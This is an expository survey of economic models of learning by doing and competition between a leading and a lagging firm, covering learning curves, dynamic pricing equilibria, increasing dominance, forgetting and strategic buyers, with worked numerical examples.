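# Learning by doing and the growth of a leader's advantage: economic models and the case of AI laboratories

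## Learning curves and what it means for a lead to grow

Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost, or rise in productivity, that a firm gains from its own accumulated activity. Workers get quicker at tasks they repeat, and engineers remove faults that appear only in production. This experience matters for competition because a firm gets it by selling. The firm that wins more orders learns more, its cost falls below its rival's, and the lower cost helps it win the next order. Since the early 1980s, economists have built models of when this loop widens one firm's lead and when something interrupts it. The same question now arises for AI laboratories, because a laboratory whose models do part of its research may improve faster as those models get better.

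### From experience to cost

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs showing that the labour cost of an airplane fell as the number already built rose. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the graphs looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales, which means that every doubling of the number built cut the cost by the same percentage.

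Economists call the relation between unit cost and accumulated experience a learning curve. The usual formula is

cost = κ · e^η

Here e is the firm's know-how, its current stock of experience, which the simplest models count in units sold. (It is not the base of natural logarithms.) The constant κ is the unit cost of a firm with one unit of know-how, and the exponent η sets how steeply cost falls. When e doubles, the share of unit cost that remains is 2^η. This share is called the progress ratio, so η is the base-2 logarithm of the progress ratio.

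With κ = 10 and a progress ratio of 0.85, each doubling of know-how lowers cost by 15%, and η is about −0.234. A firm with one unit of know-how has a cost of 10. At two units the cost is 8.50, at four 7.23, and at eight 6.14. Learning stops in this example at fifteen units, where the cost is 5.30, and further sales don't lower it. Most of the saving comes early. Moving from one unit of know-how to two saves 1.50 per item, while moving from fourteen to fifteen saves 0.09, and a firm with four units has already made 59% of the total possible saving.

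The ratio of 0.85 is an illustration. Measured ratios vary by product, and a simple fit to the records of Boeing's wartime B-17 bomber gives about 0.72.

### Scale, research and time

A firm's cost can also fall for reasons other than learning, and these affect its rivals differently. Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy (1996), in *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry*, write a firm's total cost as C(q, x), where q is what the firm produces in the current period and x is everything it produced before. With economies of scale, average cost falls as q rises. A big plant spreads its fixed expenses over more units, and a rival that builds an equally big plant gets the same cost at once. Learning by doing means that cost falls as x rises, with q held fixed. A rival can match that only by producing for itself, unless one firm's learning also lowers another firm's cost, which is called a spillover.

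A steep learning curve is not by itself a reason to expect a monopoly, because the outcome also depends on how a firm's costs vary with output at a given time. If average cost does not depend on how much the firm produces in a period, learning makes a single firm the cheapest supplier of the whole market, since two firms would each bear the high costs of early production. Petrakis and colleagues assume instead that, within any period, each extra unit costs more to make than the one before. Many firms can then learn at once, each too small to affect the price, and stronger learning does not always produce a more concentrated industry.

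Plant records rarely make it possible to separate the effects of scale and learning, because a growing plant's rate of output and cumulative output rise together while cost falls. Mishina studied Boeing's Seattle plant, which delivered 5 production-version B-17s in September 1941 and 362 in March 1944. Over roughly the same period, the direct labour in each airframe fell from 142,837 hours to 15,316. Boeing then cut production, and in December 1944 an airframe took 21,357 hours, although cumulative output was still growing. A learning curve that depends on cumulative output alone cannot explain this increase, which may have come from the lower rate of output or the plant's conversion to a newer bomber.

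Wright's list of causes mixed the two effects. He said that workers became more skilled, set-up time was spread over more units, and better tooling allowed the use of less skilled labour. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his results a learning curve.

A firm can also lower its costs through research. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) treats research and learning by doing in one framework. With research, the firm pays for an improvement first and then competes at the resulting cost. With learning by doing, the firm invests by selling more than would maximize its current profit, because the extra units lower its later costs. The difference matters most to a firm that is behind, because a firm with few customers can still spend money on research but has few sales to learn from.

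The last rival explanation is the passage of time. Some economists have replaced cumulative output with elapsed time, on the view that people think of improvements whether or not the line is running. Mishina calls this learning by thinking. If time alone lowered costs, the leader's extra sales would give it no cost advantage. Both firms would learn at the same pace whoever won the orders, and the loop from sales to cost and back to sales would not exist. The answer also matters for government policy. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that advocates of large-scale public support for an industry often argue that extra production will push it down its learning curve. That argument fails if costs would have fallen anyway.

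### A market with two firms

The standard setting is a market with two firms. In each period both firms post a price, a buyer arrives and buys one unit from one of them, and that firm's know-how rises by one. The firm with more know-how is the leader and the other is the laggard. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, analyse a market of this type in which the products differ and buyers have different tastes. Neither firm knows in advance what the next buyer prefers, so a lower price raises a firm's chance of making the sale without guaranteeing it, and even a laggard with a higher price sometimes makes a sale.

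How much a firm will give up today for lower costs later depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies profits one period away. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 1 ten periods from now is worth 0.35 today. Economists call a firm with a discount factor of zero myopic because it considers only the current sale.

Each firm's best price depends on what the other firm will charge, now and later, so the models usually define a stable outcome as a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each firm's strategy is in effect a table with one price for every combination of the two firms' know-how. If each firm's know-how runs from 1 to 15, there are 225 combinations, or states, so each table has 225 prices. The two tables form a Markov perfect equilibrium if neither firm could raise its expected discounted profit from any starting state by changing only its own table.

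This imposes two restrictions. First, prices depend only on the current state, so a rival's price cut five sales ago affects a firm's price today only through its effect on each firm's current know-how. Second, the strategies must be best replies from every state, including states the market may never reach. This rules out empty threats, so a leader cannot deter its rival from competing aggressively by threatening a ruinous price war that it would do better to call off when the time came.

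### Four things a growing lead can mean

When people say a leader is pulling away, they may mean that its lead in know-how is growing, or its cost advantage, its chance of winning the next sale, or its long-run market share. One of these can grow while another shrinks.

The table compares the firms' know-how and costs, using the formula above with κ = 10 and a progress ratio of 0.85. The leader stays four units of know-how ahead as both firms advance.

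| Laggard's know-how | Leader's know-how | Laggard's cost | Leader's cost | Cost gap | Leader's cost as a share of laggard's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10.00 | 6.86 | 3.14 | 69% |
| 6 | 10 | 6.57 | 5.83 | 0.74 | 89% |
| 11 | 15 | 5.70 | 5.30 | 0.40 | 93% |

The lead in know-how is the same in every row, but the cost gap shrinks to about an eighth of its initial size. After the last row the gap disappears, because the leader has nothing more to learn and the laggard needs only four more sales to reach the same cost.

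A cost gap can shrink even while the gap in know-how widens. If the laggard moves from two units to four and the leader from four to eight, the leader's advantage in know-how grows from two units to four, but its cost advantage falls from 1.275 to 1.08. The leader's cost is 85% of the laggard's in both cases, because under this formula the ratio of the two costs depends only on the ratio of the two stocks of know-how. To hold a constant percentage advantage, a leader must therefore keep a constant multiple of its rival's experience, which takes an ever larger lead in units.

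How much a cost advantage raises a firm's chance of winning a sale depends on prices and buyers' tastes. A cost gap of 0.40 may decide nearly every sale if buyers see the two products as almost the same, while a gap of 3.14 may sway only some buyers if they have strong preferences. The laggard may also charge less than its own cost to win a sale for the experience.

A leader can be more likely than its rival to win each sale for a while and still not keep a larger market share in the long run. Suppose the leader has twelve units of know-how, the laggard has four, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning each sale. The laggard needs eleven more sales to reach the end of its learning curve. With 40% of the market, it gets there after about 28 sales on average. The two firms then have equal costs, and the leader no longer has an advantage.

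### Names for dominance

Increasing dominance means the leader is more likely than the laggard to win the next sale. In models where firms compete through research rather than sales, it means the expected gap between them grows. The two definitions are equivalent when each sale brings one unit of know-how and neither firm has reached the end of its learning curve. If the leader wins with probability p, the gap in know-how grows by one with probability p and shrinks by one with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half.

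The threshold is higher for cost than for know-how. With twelve units against four, a sale to the leader widens the cost gap by 0.10 and a sale to the laggard narrows it by 0.37. At p = 0.6, the know-how gap grows by 0.2 per sale on average, while the cost gap shrinks by 0.085. The leader would have to win about 78% of sales to maintain its cost advantage. So the laggard can steadily close the cost gap even under increasing dominance.

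Increasing increasing dominance is a stronger property than increasing dominance. It means that a firm's chance of winning the next sale rises with the length of its lead. For example, a leader has this property if it wins 55% of sales when it is one unit ahead, 60% when it is two ahead and 65% when it is three ahead. A leader that wins 60% when it is one unit ahead but 55% when it is three ahead has only increasing dominance. It still tends to extend its lead, but that tendency weakens as the lead grows.

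Market dominance is a large and lasting inequality in market shares, which increasing dominance may or may not produce. Economists often measure this inequality with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. A 60–40 split gives 0.52 and a 90–10 split gives 0.82, so a moderate lead raises the index only slightly above its value for equal firms. The index is the same whichever firm has the larger share, so a steady high value does not mean that the same firm led throughout.

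Athey and Schmutzler make a related distinction in different terms. They call increasing dominance weak when leading firms invest more in improving their position, and strong when those firms also gain market share. In a growing market, weak increasing dominance does not guarantee the strong form. Suppose the leader sells 60 units and the laggard 40, and improvements by both firms add 22 units to the leader's sales and 20 to the laggard's. The leader has gained more units, but its share has fallen from 60% to just under 58%.

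### Pulling away or catching up

On the cost side, some forces widen the lead and others narrow it. A leader sells more units, usually at a higher markup, so a given cut in unit cost is worth more to it. Athey and Schmutzler show that in many common models of competition this is enough for myopic leaders to invest more than myopic laggards, provided that improvement does not cost the leaders much more. But a given sale does not lower both firms' unit costs by the same amount. In the example with twelve units against four, one more unit of know-how saves the leader 0.10 on each later item and the laggard 0.37. If they share the next hundred sales 60 to 40 and learn nothing further, the extra unit is worth about 6 to the leader and about 15 to the laggard.

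That comparison is crude because it leaves out what the firms would have learned later and how each would respond to the other. When firms look far enough ahead, such responses can overturn increasing dominance. Athey and Schmutzler cite semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft as industries in which lagging firms have at times invested heavily and taken the lead. The outcome depends heavily on how low a price each firm will accept for a sale that also gives it experience.

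## How firms price when each sale lowers later costs

A firm will accept a lower price for a sale when the experience it gains is worth more to it. That value depends partly on how its rival will respond. Economists first analyzed this for firms that choose how much to produce, and then for firms that set prices.

### Producing more now to pay less later

Petrakis and colleagues model a competitive industry in which each firm is too small to influence the market price. They define a firm's net marginal cost as the cost of making one more unit today minus the discounted saving that unit brings later. Each firm expands output until its net marginal cost equals the market price, so its last units cost more to make than they sell for. Firms that stay in the industry lose money in the first period and earn it back in the second.

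With only two firms, each must also consider how its own learning will affect the other's behaviour. Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, modelled an industry with a learning curve and used a two-period version to compare two kinds of equilibrium. In an open-loop equilibrium, each firm fixes its output for both periods at the start, taking the other's plan as given. In a closed-loop equilibrium, each firm chooses its second-period output after seeing the first period's results, so a firm can influence its rival's later output by learning more now. Spence studied the larger model through calculated examples. He assumed that demand has constant elasticity, and Reshidi notes in a thesis on similar models that this assumption leads to equations that can only be solved numerically.

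Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance*, used linear demand, which makes the two-period case solvable by hand. Cabral and Riordan (1997), in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*, later extended that model and wrote out its formulas. The price is a minus the firms' total output. Every unit costs b in the first period, and each unit a firm makes then lowers its own second-period unit cost by γ. If firm i makes qᵢ in the first period and its rival makes qⱼ, firm i's second-period profit is

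((a − b + 2γqᵢ − γqⱼ) / 3)²

A firm's own learning raises this profit, and its rival's learning lowers it.

Suppose a is 20, b is 8, γ is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives each firm's output under three assumptions about how the two firms plan.

| How the firms plan | First-period output | Second-period output |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Open-loop | 4.72 | 4.79 |
| Closed-loop | 4.97 | 4.83 |

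In the open-loop case, a firm counts only the direct saving from producing one more unit now, which is 0.50 on each of its 4.79 later units. After discounting, this is worth 2.15, so the firm acts as if its first-period cost were 5.85 instead of 8. In the closed-loop case, the firm also counts its rival's response. Lower costs lead the firm to produce more in the second period, and its rival then produces less, which keeps the price from falling as far. With linear demand, this adds exactly a third to the value of the saving, and the firm acts as if its first-period cost were 5.10.

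Fudenberg and Tirole show in a general model that output rises over time if firms ignore their influence on each other, but that strategic incentives can make it fall. In the example, output rises from 4.72 to 4.79 without these incentives and falls from 4.97 to 4.83 with them. Falling output in a young industry therefore doesn't prove that its firms have stopped learning.

### What a sale is worth

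The two firms in these examples are identical, so neither has a lead to extend. Cabral and Riordan (1994) analysed a market with two sellers whose know-how can diverge one sale at a time. They assumed that a seller's cost stops falling once its know-how reaches a certain level, and showed that the market has a single Markov perfect equilibrium.

Because the learning curve has a bottom, the model can be solved backwards. Once both firms have finished learning, a sale affects only current profit, so the two firms' prices are easy to find. Those prices give the value of reaching that state, which determines prices one sale earlier, and so on back to the start. The method fails if firms can forget, because it requires that know-how never fall.

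Consider one firm in any state. Its unit cost is c, it charges p, and it wins the sale with probability P. Let W be its expected discounted profit from the next period on if it wins, and L the same quantity if it loses. With discount factor δ, its expected profit is

P · (p − c + δW) + (1 − P) · δL

Collecting the terms that contain P gives

δL + P · (p − [c − δ(W − L)])

The firm receives δL whatever it charges today. The prize, W − L, is how much winning this sale instead of losing it raises the firm's future profits. The expression in square brackets is the firm's virtual marginal cost, its unit cost minus the discounted prize. A forward-looking firm with a unit cost of 10 and a discounted prize of 2 sets the same price as a myopic firm with a unit cost of 8, if both face the same rival price.

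The markup depends on how buyers respond to price. A convenient assumption is logit demand, under which

P = 1 / (1 + exp((p − p′) / σ))

Here p′ is the rival's price and σ measures how strongly buyers' tastes differ. When σ is small, buyers regard the products as close substitutes and a small price difference decides most sales. A slightly higher price brings the firm more money if it wins but lowers its chance of winning, at the rate P(1 − P)/σ. At the best price, these two effects balance:

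price = unit cost − discounted prize + σ / (1 − P)

The last term is the markup. It is larger for the firm that is more likely to win.

### Two reasons to want the sale

A firm gains from a sale because it learns and because its rival doesn't. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (2016) calls these the advantage-building motive and the advantage-denying motive. The first is the firm's gain from making the sale rather than having nobody make it, in which case neither firm learns. The second is its gain from having nobody make the sale rather than the rival. Together the two gains make up the prize.

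A market with the shortest possible learning curve shows the size of each. A firm's first unit costs 10 and every later unit costs 8.50. Suppose σ is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and every buyer buys from one of the two firms.

Once both firms have made a sale, neither has anything more to learn. Each charges 10.50, a markup of 2, and wins half the time, so it earns 1 per period on average and has an expected discounted profit of 10. When only the leader has made a sale, its expected discounted profit is 10.15 and the laggard's is 8.66. Before either firm has made a sale, each has an expected discounted profit of 8.79.

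At the start, winning the first sale is worth about 1.5 more than losing it. The advantage-building motive accounts for 1.36 of this and the advantage-denying motive for 0.13. Both firms charge 10.65, whereas myopic firms would charge 12.

After the first sale, the leader has nothing more to learn, so it wants the next sale only to keep the laggard from catching up, which is worth 0.15 to it. The laggard has no further learning by the leader to prevent, so it wants the sale only for its own experience, which is worth 1.34.

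Forward-looking firms can charge less than their current unit cost without trying to drive a rival out of the market. In the example, the opening price of 10.65 is above the unit cost of 10 only because the products are quite different. If σ falls to 0.25, the prize hardly changes but the markup shrinks to 0.50, and both firms open at about 9.10. Neither firm can leave this market, so the low price cannot drive a rival out. The analysis changes when a firm can leave.

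### When the leader charges less

Under logit demand with equal tastes for the two products, the firm with the lower virtual marginal cost always charges the lower price. If it charged the same or more, it would win at most half the sales, so its markup would be no larger than its rival's. But a lower cost plus a markup that is no larger gives a lower price, a contradiction.

The firm with the lower virtual marginal cost is thus more likely to win the next sale. The leader has the lower unit cost, so if it also has the larger prize, it charges less. If the laggard has the larger prize, the difference in prizes offsets some or all of the leader's cost advantage.

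The difference between the two prizes has a simple form. Write V(i, j) for the expected discounted profit of a firm with know-how i whose rival has know-how j. Let the leader have i units and the laggard j, and suppose neither has reached the bottom. Then

leader's prize = V(i+1, j) − V(i, j+1)

laggard's prize = V(j+1, i) − V(j, i+1)

Subtracting the second line from the first and regrouping gives

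[V(i+1, j) + V(j, i+1)] − [V(i, j+1) + V(j+1, i)]

The first bracket is the joint value, meaning the sum of both firms' expected profits, after the leader wins, and the second is the joint value after the laggard wins. The leader's prize minus the laggard's equals the first bracket minus the second. The same holds when one firm has reached the bottom of its learning curve, except that a sale no longer adds to that firm's know-how.

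This identity gives the condition for increasing dominance. The leader charges less, and is more likely to win, exactly when its unit cost advantage exceeds the discounted difference between the laggard's prize and its own. In the example, joint value is 18.81 if the leader wins the second sale, since nothing changes, and 20.00 if the laggard wins it. The laggard's prize is therefore larger by 1.19, or 1.07 after discounting. The leader's cost advantage is 1.50, so its virtual marginal cost is lower by 0.43. Because the leader also adds a larger markup, its price is only 0.14 lower, at 10.52 against the laggard's 10.66. It wins 54% of the time.

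Either firm can have the larger prize, even in this small market. With a discount factor of 0.1, the leader's prize is 0.64 and the laggard's is 0.43. Firms this impatient care mostly about the next period, and in any single period two unequal firms earn more in total than two equal ones, because the leader gains more from its cost advantage than the laggard loses. Joint value is therefore higher if the leader wins and the gap stays open. With a discount factor of 0.9, the laggard takes into account savings on many later units. It cuts prices to catch up, which lowers the firms' combined profit until it succeeds. Joint value is therefore higher if the laggard wins and the price cuts end.

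### Very impatient and very patient firms

Cabral and Riordan prove that increasing dominance and increasing increasing dominance both hold if the discount factor is low enough or high enough, though for quite different reasons in the two cases.

At the low end, the prize has almost no effect on prices. Each firm charges roughly its unit cost plus a markup, so the firm with lower costs charges less. A longer lead over a given laggard means a larger cost advantage and a better chance of winning each sale. On the fifteen-unit learning curve from the previous section, with σ equal to 1, a myopic leader with five units of know-how wins 53% of sales against a laggard with four. A leader with eight units wins 59%, and one with twelve wins 63%.

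When firms discount the future very little, the future benefit of a sale nearly cancels the difference in their unit costs. A laggard with four units of know-how has a unit cost of 7.23, compared with 5.30 for a firm at the bottom of the curve. But the laggard has to make its expensive units at some point to reach the bottom, so making one today only brings that expense forward. If the firm doesn't discount the future at all, the change in timing costs nothing, and the true cost of an extra sale is the cost of one more unit at the end of the curve, 5.30. The same reasoning applies to a leader with twelve units and a unit cost of 5.58, so without discounting both firms act as if they had already finished learning.

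A little discounting breaks the tie in the leader's favour. A sale today brings forward all the expensive units a firm has yet to make, and a firm that discounts the future would rather delay them. The laggard still has eleven to make, which will cost 8.79 more in total than eleven units made at the bottom of the learning curve. The leader has three, with a total excess of 0.55. Bringing these units forward is therefore worse for the laggard, so its virtual marginal cost stays slightly higher than the leader's. This difference grows with the leader's lead, and the leader's chance of winning the sale therefore grows too.

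The resulting advantage can be tiny. The next table uses the one-step learning curve again, in the state where only the leader has made a sale.

| Discount factor | Leader's virtual marginal cost | Laggard's virtual marginal cost | Leader's price | Laggard's price | Leader's chance of the next sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.50 | 10.00 | 11.13 | 11.61 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 8.21 | 9.63 | 10.79 | 11.26 | 61% |
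| 0.9 | 8.36 | 8.79 | 10.52 | 10.66 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 8.49 | 8.53 | 10.50 | 10.52 | 50.4% |

Increasing dominance holds in every row, but in the last row the leader's chance of winning a sale is barely above one half. The theorem for patient firms shows that the leader has an advantage but not how large it is, so it gives no reason to expect one firm to take most of the market.

The model's discount factor applies to the interval between sales, so it can be close to one even when discounting matters. The importance of discounting depends on how much value the savings lose over the time it takes to move down the learning curve. For example, a firm that discounts profits by 5% a year and competes for a hundred orders a year has a discount factor of about 0.9995 per order. If it needs thousands of orders to finish learning, it will still wait decades for some of the savings, which will be worth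 much less to it as a result.

The theorem does not cover discount factors between the two extremes. If there is only one step to learn, the leader charges less than the laggard at every discount factor below 1. On longer learning curves, the laggard's extra prize can exceed the leader's cost advantage, and the laggard then charges less.

### Why firms may lose from learning

Cabral and Riordan find that, because of increasing dominance, both firms expect to earn less when learning lowers their costs than they would if their costs never fell.

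This follows from the rearranged profit formula, in which a firm's expected profit equals the discounted value of losing today's sale plus what it expects to earn today above its virtual marginal cost. The same formula applies to the value of losing today's sale, then to the value of losing the next one, and so on. The firm's total expected profit therefore equals the discounted sum of its expected earnings above virtual marginal cost along a path on which it loses every sale. Calculating profit along this path does not mean that the firm will actually keep losing.

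On that path, the firm is level with its rival in the first period and behind in every later one. In the one-step example, it earns 1 in the first period and 0.87 in each later period, because its higher virtual marginal cost makes it win less often and at a smaller markup. With a discount factor of 0.9, its profits are worth 8.79. Without learning, both firms' unit costs would stay at 10, and each would earn 1 per period, worth 10 at the same discount factor. The argument holds for any learning curve on which the laggard always has the lower chance of winning. Increasing increasing dominance guarantees this, because level firms each win half the time and the leader's chance rises as its lead grows.

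Each firm cuts its early prices to avoid falling behind, and together the two firms lose more from these cuts than the eventual winner gains from its lead. Neither firm can do better by refusing to compete for experience, because it would then fall behind.

Buyers receive the benefit of learning. Without it, they would pay 12 in every period, or 120 in discounted terms. With it, they pay about 105.3. They save 14.7, of which about 12.3 comes from lower production costs and 2.4 from the firms' lost profits. Learning benefits society in this market, even though neither seller would choose it.

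The firms' loss from learning depends on the assumption that total sales are fixed. Every buyer buys one unit at any price, so a fall in both firms' costs does not increase sales, and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. In the quantity-setting example, lower prices increase total sales, and learning raises each firm's discounted profit from 30.4 to 31.2 in the closed-loop case. Each firm would have earned 35.6 if both had learned but planned myopically, so competition for experience removes most of the potential gain.

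Fudenberg and Tirole also conclude from their two-period model that more learning raises welfare. In *How Efficient is Dynamic Competition*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2017) compare the equilibria of a learning-by-doing model with the choices of a planner who maximizes the total benefit to buyers and firms. They find that competition sacrifices little of that benefit.

Fudenberg and Tirole show that a monopolist, which faces no competition for experience, learns more slowly than is best for society. Even with two firms, they find that competition is too weak once the early contest for experience is over and the industry has matured. In their model, a government could raise welfare with a self-financing scheme of taxes and subsidies that shifts the incentive to produce towards this later phase.

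## When the laggard's price cuts close the gap

The leader reaches the bottom of the learning curve first, and from then on only the laggard's costs can fall. If neither firm can forget or leave the market, the laggard eventually catches up, because it has some chance of winning each sale. Prices determine how long this takes, and the laggard has a strong reason to keep its price low.

### How a large cost gap becomes a small price gap

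Take again the shortest possible learning curve, on which a firm's first unit costs 10 and every later unit costs 8.50. The leader has made one sale and the laggard none. Let σ be 1 and the discount factor 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If both firms were myopic, the leader would win 62% of the time. The table shows what happens when both firms look ahead.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | 8.50 | 10.00 |
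| Discounted prize | 0.07 | 1.36 |
| Virtual marginal cost | 8.43 | 8.64 |
| Markup | 2.07 | 1.93 |
| Price | 10.50 | 10.57 |
| Chance of the sale | 52% | 48% |

The cost gap is 1.50 but the price gap is only 0.07, because the laggard has far more to gain from the sale than the leader. The laggard earns an average of 0.28 per period while it is behind and will earn 1.00 once it catches up. If it loses today's sale, it will stay behind for about two more periods on average, each costing it 0.72, so its prize is about 1.43 before discounting to today. The leader earns 1.04 per period while it is ahead and 1.00 after the laggard catches up, so two more periods in the lead are worth only 0.07 to it.

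The leader gains little from being ahead because it must match most of the laggard's price cuts. If both firms were myopic, the leader would earn 1.63 per period instead of 1.04. The price cuts also hurt the laggard while they last. Together the two firms earn 1.31 per period while the gap is open and 2.00 once it has closed, so their joint value is 42.00 if the laggard wins the sale and 40.65 if the leader does. The laggard therefore has the larger prize, since the previous section showed that the larger prize belongs to the firm whose win leads to the higher joint value.

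On such a short learning curve, the price cuts don't speed up the laggard's progress much. The laggard takes 2.1 periods on average to win the one sale it needs, compared with 2.6 if both firms were myopic. The cuts reduce the leader's profit more than they shorten its lead.

The laggard even catches up slightly faster than is best for society. In this state, a planner who cared only about production costs and buyers' tastes would give the laggard 46% of sales, because a second cheap supplier benefits later buyers who prefer it, whereas under competition the laggard gets 48%.

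The leader still charges less than the laggard in this example, as it does on any learning curve with a single step. *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power* (Deng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves this under logit demand for a cost gap of any size. The laggard's price cuts can bring the leader's chance of making the sale close to one half but never below it.

### When the laggard charges less

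This guarantee does not extend to longer learning curves. Cabral and Riordan proved increasing dominance only when firms are very impatient or very patient. For discount factors in between, they gave counterexamples with two steps of learning. In these, increasing dominance fails because the laggard's larger prize outweighs the leader's cost advantage.

These examples show that learning by doing does not always lead to increasing dominance. A firm can have lower costs than its rival, charge a higher price and expect its lead to shrink. Whether this happens depends on the size of each step on the learning curve and on the discount factor.

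Forgetting can give the laggard another reason to cut its price. An earlier paper, *Bargaining and Dynamic Competition* (Deng, Jia and colleagues, 2024), studies a market with three levels of know-how, at which a unit costs 10, 3 and 1.48. In each period, a firm may lose a level. When sellers set prices and the leader is at the third level and the laggard at the second, the laggard wins more than half of sales, because it has more to lose from missing one. If it fails to sell, it has about a 6% chance of falling back to a unit cost of 10. The leader has about a 9% chance of slipping if it fails to sell, but its cost would rise only to 3.

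### A lead that fades

Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and Satterthwaite (2010) studied a longer curve in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*. Their two firms have up to thirty units of know-how, but costs stop falling at fifteen. A firm with e units loses one in a given period with probability

1 − (1 − δ)^e

In this formula, δ is the forgetting rate, not the discount factor. A firm with more know-how is more likely to lose some of it. With a forgetting rate of 0.03, a firm with eight units of know-how has a 22% chance of losing one in each period, while a firm with four has an 11% chance. A leader must therefore keep selling to maintain its know-how.

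In one equilibrium of this model, the leader pulls far ahead early and then loses its advantage. The table shows the two firms as they move through four states. The costs come from the first section's learning curve, with a progress ratio of 0.85.

| Leader's know-how | Laggard's know-how | Leader's cost | Laggard's cost | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6.14 | 10.00 | 3.86 |
| 11 | 4 | 5.70 | 7.23 | 1.53 |
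| 14 | 9 | 5.39 | 5.97 | 0.59 |
| 17 | 17 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0 |

Between the first two rows, each firm gains three units of know-how. The leader is still seven units ahead, but its cost advantage has fallen by 60%. The laggard then gains know-how faster, and by the last row both firms have passed the point where costs stop falling.

At first the leader has the larger prize, meaning it gains more from winning each sale, and this helps it maintain its lead. As the laggard learns, its prize overtakes the leader's, and it prices more aggressively relative to its costs. By then the leader has little left to learn and gains from a sale mainly by delaying the laggard's learning.

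Elsewhere in the model, the laggard undercuts the leader. When the leader has 26 units of know-how and the laggard has 10, the leader charges 6.83 and the laggard 6.44. The laggard wins 60% of the time, although its unit cost is 5.83 and the leader's is 5.30. Applying the pricing rule from the previous section to these prices gives a discounted prize of about 1.87 for the laggard and about 0.15 for the leader. The laggard still needs five more units to finish learning. The leader could lose eleven units before its cost began to rise, so another unit adds only a little protection against forgetting.

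A fading lead is only one possible outcome when firms can forget. For some combinations of learning and forgetting, the model has several equilibria. In some of them, when the laggard gets close, the leader starts a price war that pushes it back, and the lead can last a long time. Costs alone do not determine the outcome, because each firm's best price also depends on what it expects the other to do later.

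### Buyers who think about the next purchase

In the models so far, each buyer cares only about the current purchase. An airline or a government agency that expects to buy again has a reason to keep two suppliers in business, even if one is cheaper today. Lewis and Yildirim (2002) model the extreme case, a market with a single long-lived buyer. The buyer spreads its orders between two suppliers to keep them competing, even though this raises the prices it pays.

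*Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers* (Sweeting, Jia and colleagues, 2022) studies markets between these two extremes. Each buyer in the model expects to receive a fixed share of buyers' total future gains from the market. The share is zero for a buyer who ignores the future, one for a single customer, and 0.1 for each of ten equal buyers. Sellers don't forget what they have learned, but they can leave the market, so a laggard that sells too little may exit before it can catch up.

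In the main example, costs fall by 25% with each doubling of know-how. When buyers ignore the future, the market has three equilibria. In one, both sellers always stay. In another, the market usually ends up with a single seller, and the expected long-run Herfindahl index is 0.96. The third can also end in monopoly but is less likely to, with an expected index of 0.58. Once learning is over, two sellers charge 5.24 each, while a monopolist charges 8.54. From then on, the market's total discounted value to buyers is 114.57 with two sellers and 34.99 with one.

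In the most concentrated of these equilibria, when the leader has three units of know-how and the laggard has one, the leader charges 0.56 and the laggard 4.15. Both prices are below cost, but the leader's is so much lower that a buyer who ignores the future chooses the laggard only 2.7% of the time. The laggard has about a 22% chance of leaving the market if it loses the sale but will never want to leave if it wins, so a single purchase can preserve competition permanently.

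If each buyer expects a tenth of the future gains and the sellers' strategies stay the same, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 2.7% to 30.6%. If buyers ignored the future, the laggard would have to cut its price by about 2.8 to get the same increase under logit demand. A buyer who expects a tenth of the gains is in effect willing to pay that much extra to keep a second supplier.

The sellers' incentives then change too. A laggard that expects more orders has more to gain from staying, and the leader has less to gain from denying it a sale, because a surviving laggard will win more sales later. When Sweeting and colleagues let prices and exit decisions adjust, they found that the two equilibria that can end in monopoly disappear once each buyer's share exceeds 0.142, which corresponds to about seven equal buyers. This leaves only the equilibrium with two lasting sellers. Because their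 main search method can miss equilibria, they checked the result with a second algorithm that looks specifically for outcomes where one seller leaves and the other becomes a permanent monopolist.

The threshold depends on how similar the products are. When σ is 0.8 instead of 1, making the products closer substitutes, a lasting duopoly becomes the only outcome found when each buyer's share is at least 0.5, the equivalent of two equal buyers. Two surviving sellers earn lower profits when their products are more similar, so a laggard needs more support to stay in the market.

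Forward-looking buyers also matter less when learning is slower. With σ equal to 1 and a progress ratio above 0.803, Sweeting and colleagues found only equilibria in which both sellers stay, whether or not buyers look ahead. They cite a 1985 survey by Ghemawat in which the progress ratio averaged 0.85 across 97 studies. At that ratio, their model produces no monopoly even when buyers don't look ahead. Buyers' foresight can prevent a monopoly on steeper learning curves, where an early lead brings a larger cost advantage.

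If buyers favour whichever seller is behind, each seller has less reason to fight for an early lead, so early prices rise. In the equilibrium with two lasting sellers, buyers gain less in total as their share of future gains increases. Production costs also rise, because buyers send more orders to the seller with less experience. One of the equilibria that can end in monopoly is better for buyers overall than a lasting duopoly, because low early prices more than make up for the risk of high prices later. Buyers who look ahead can eliminate that equilibrium and unintentionally leave themselves worse off, because each considers only its own share of future gains and can't commit to ignoring it when its turn to buy arrives.

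### Buyers who negotiate

Large customers often negotiate prices as well as plan ahead. In these models, giving buyers more bargaining power usually strengthens the leader's position, even though the leader has the larger markup to lose.

Deng and colleagues assume that each buyer negotiates separately with both sellers and then chooses between the agreed prices. The buyer's bargaining weight runs from 0, where sellers set prices as in the earlier models, to 1, where buyers have all the bargaining power and prices equal unit costs. In the main model, each buyer buys only once and does not consider how the purchase affects later competition.

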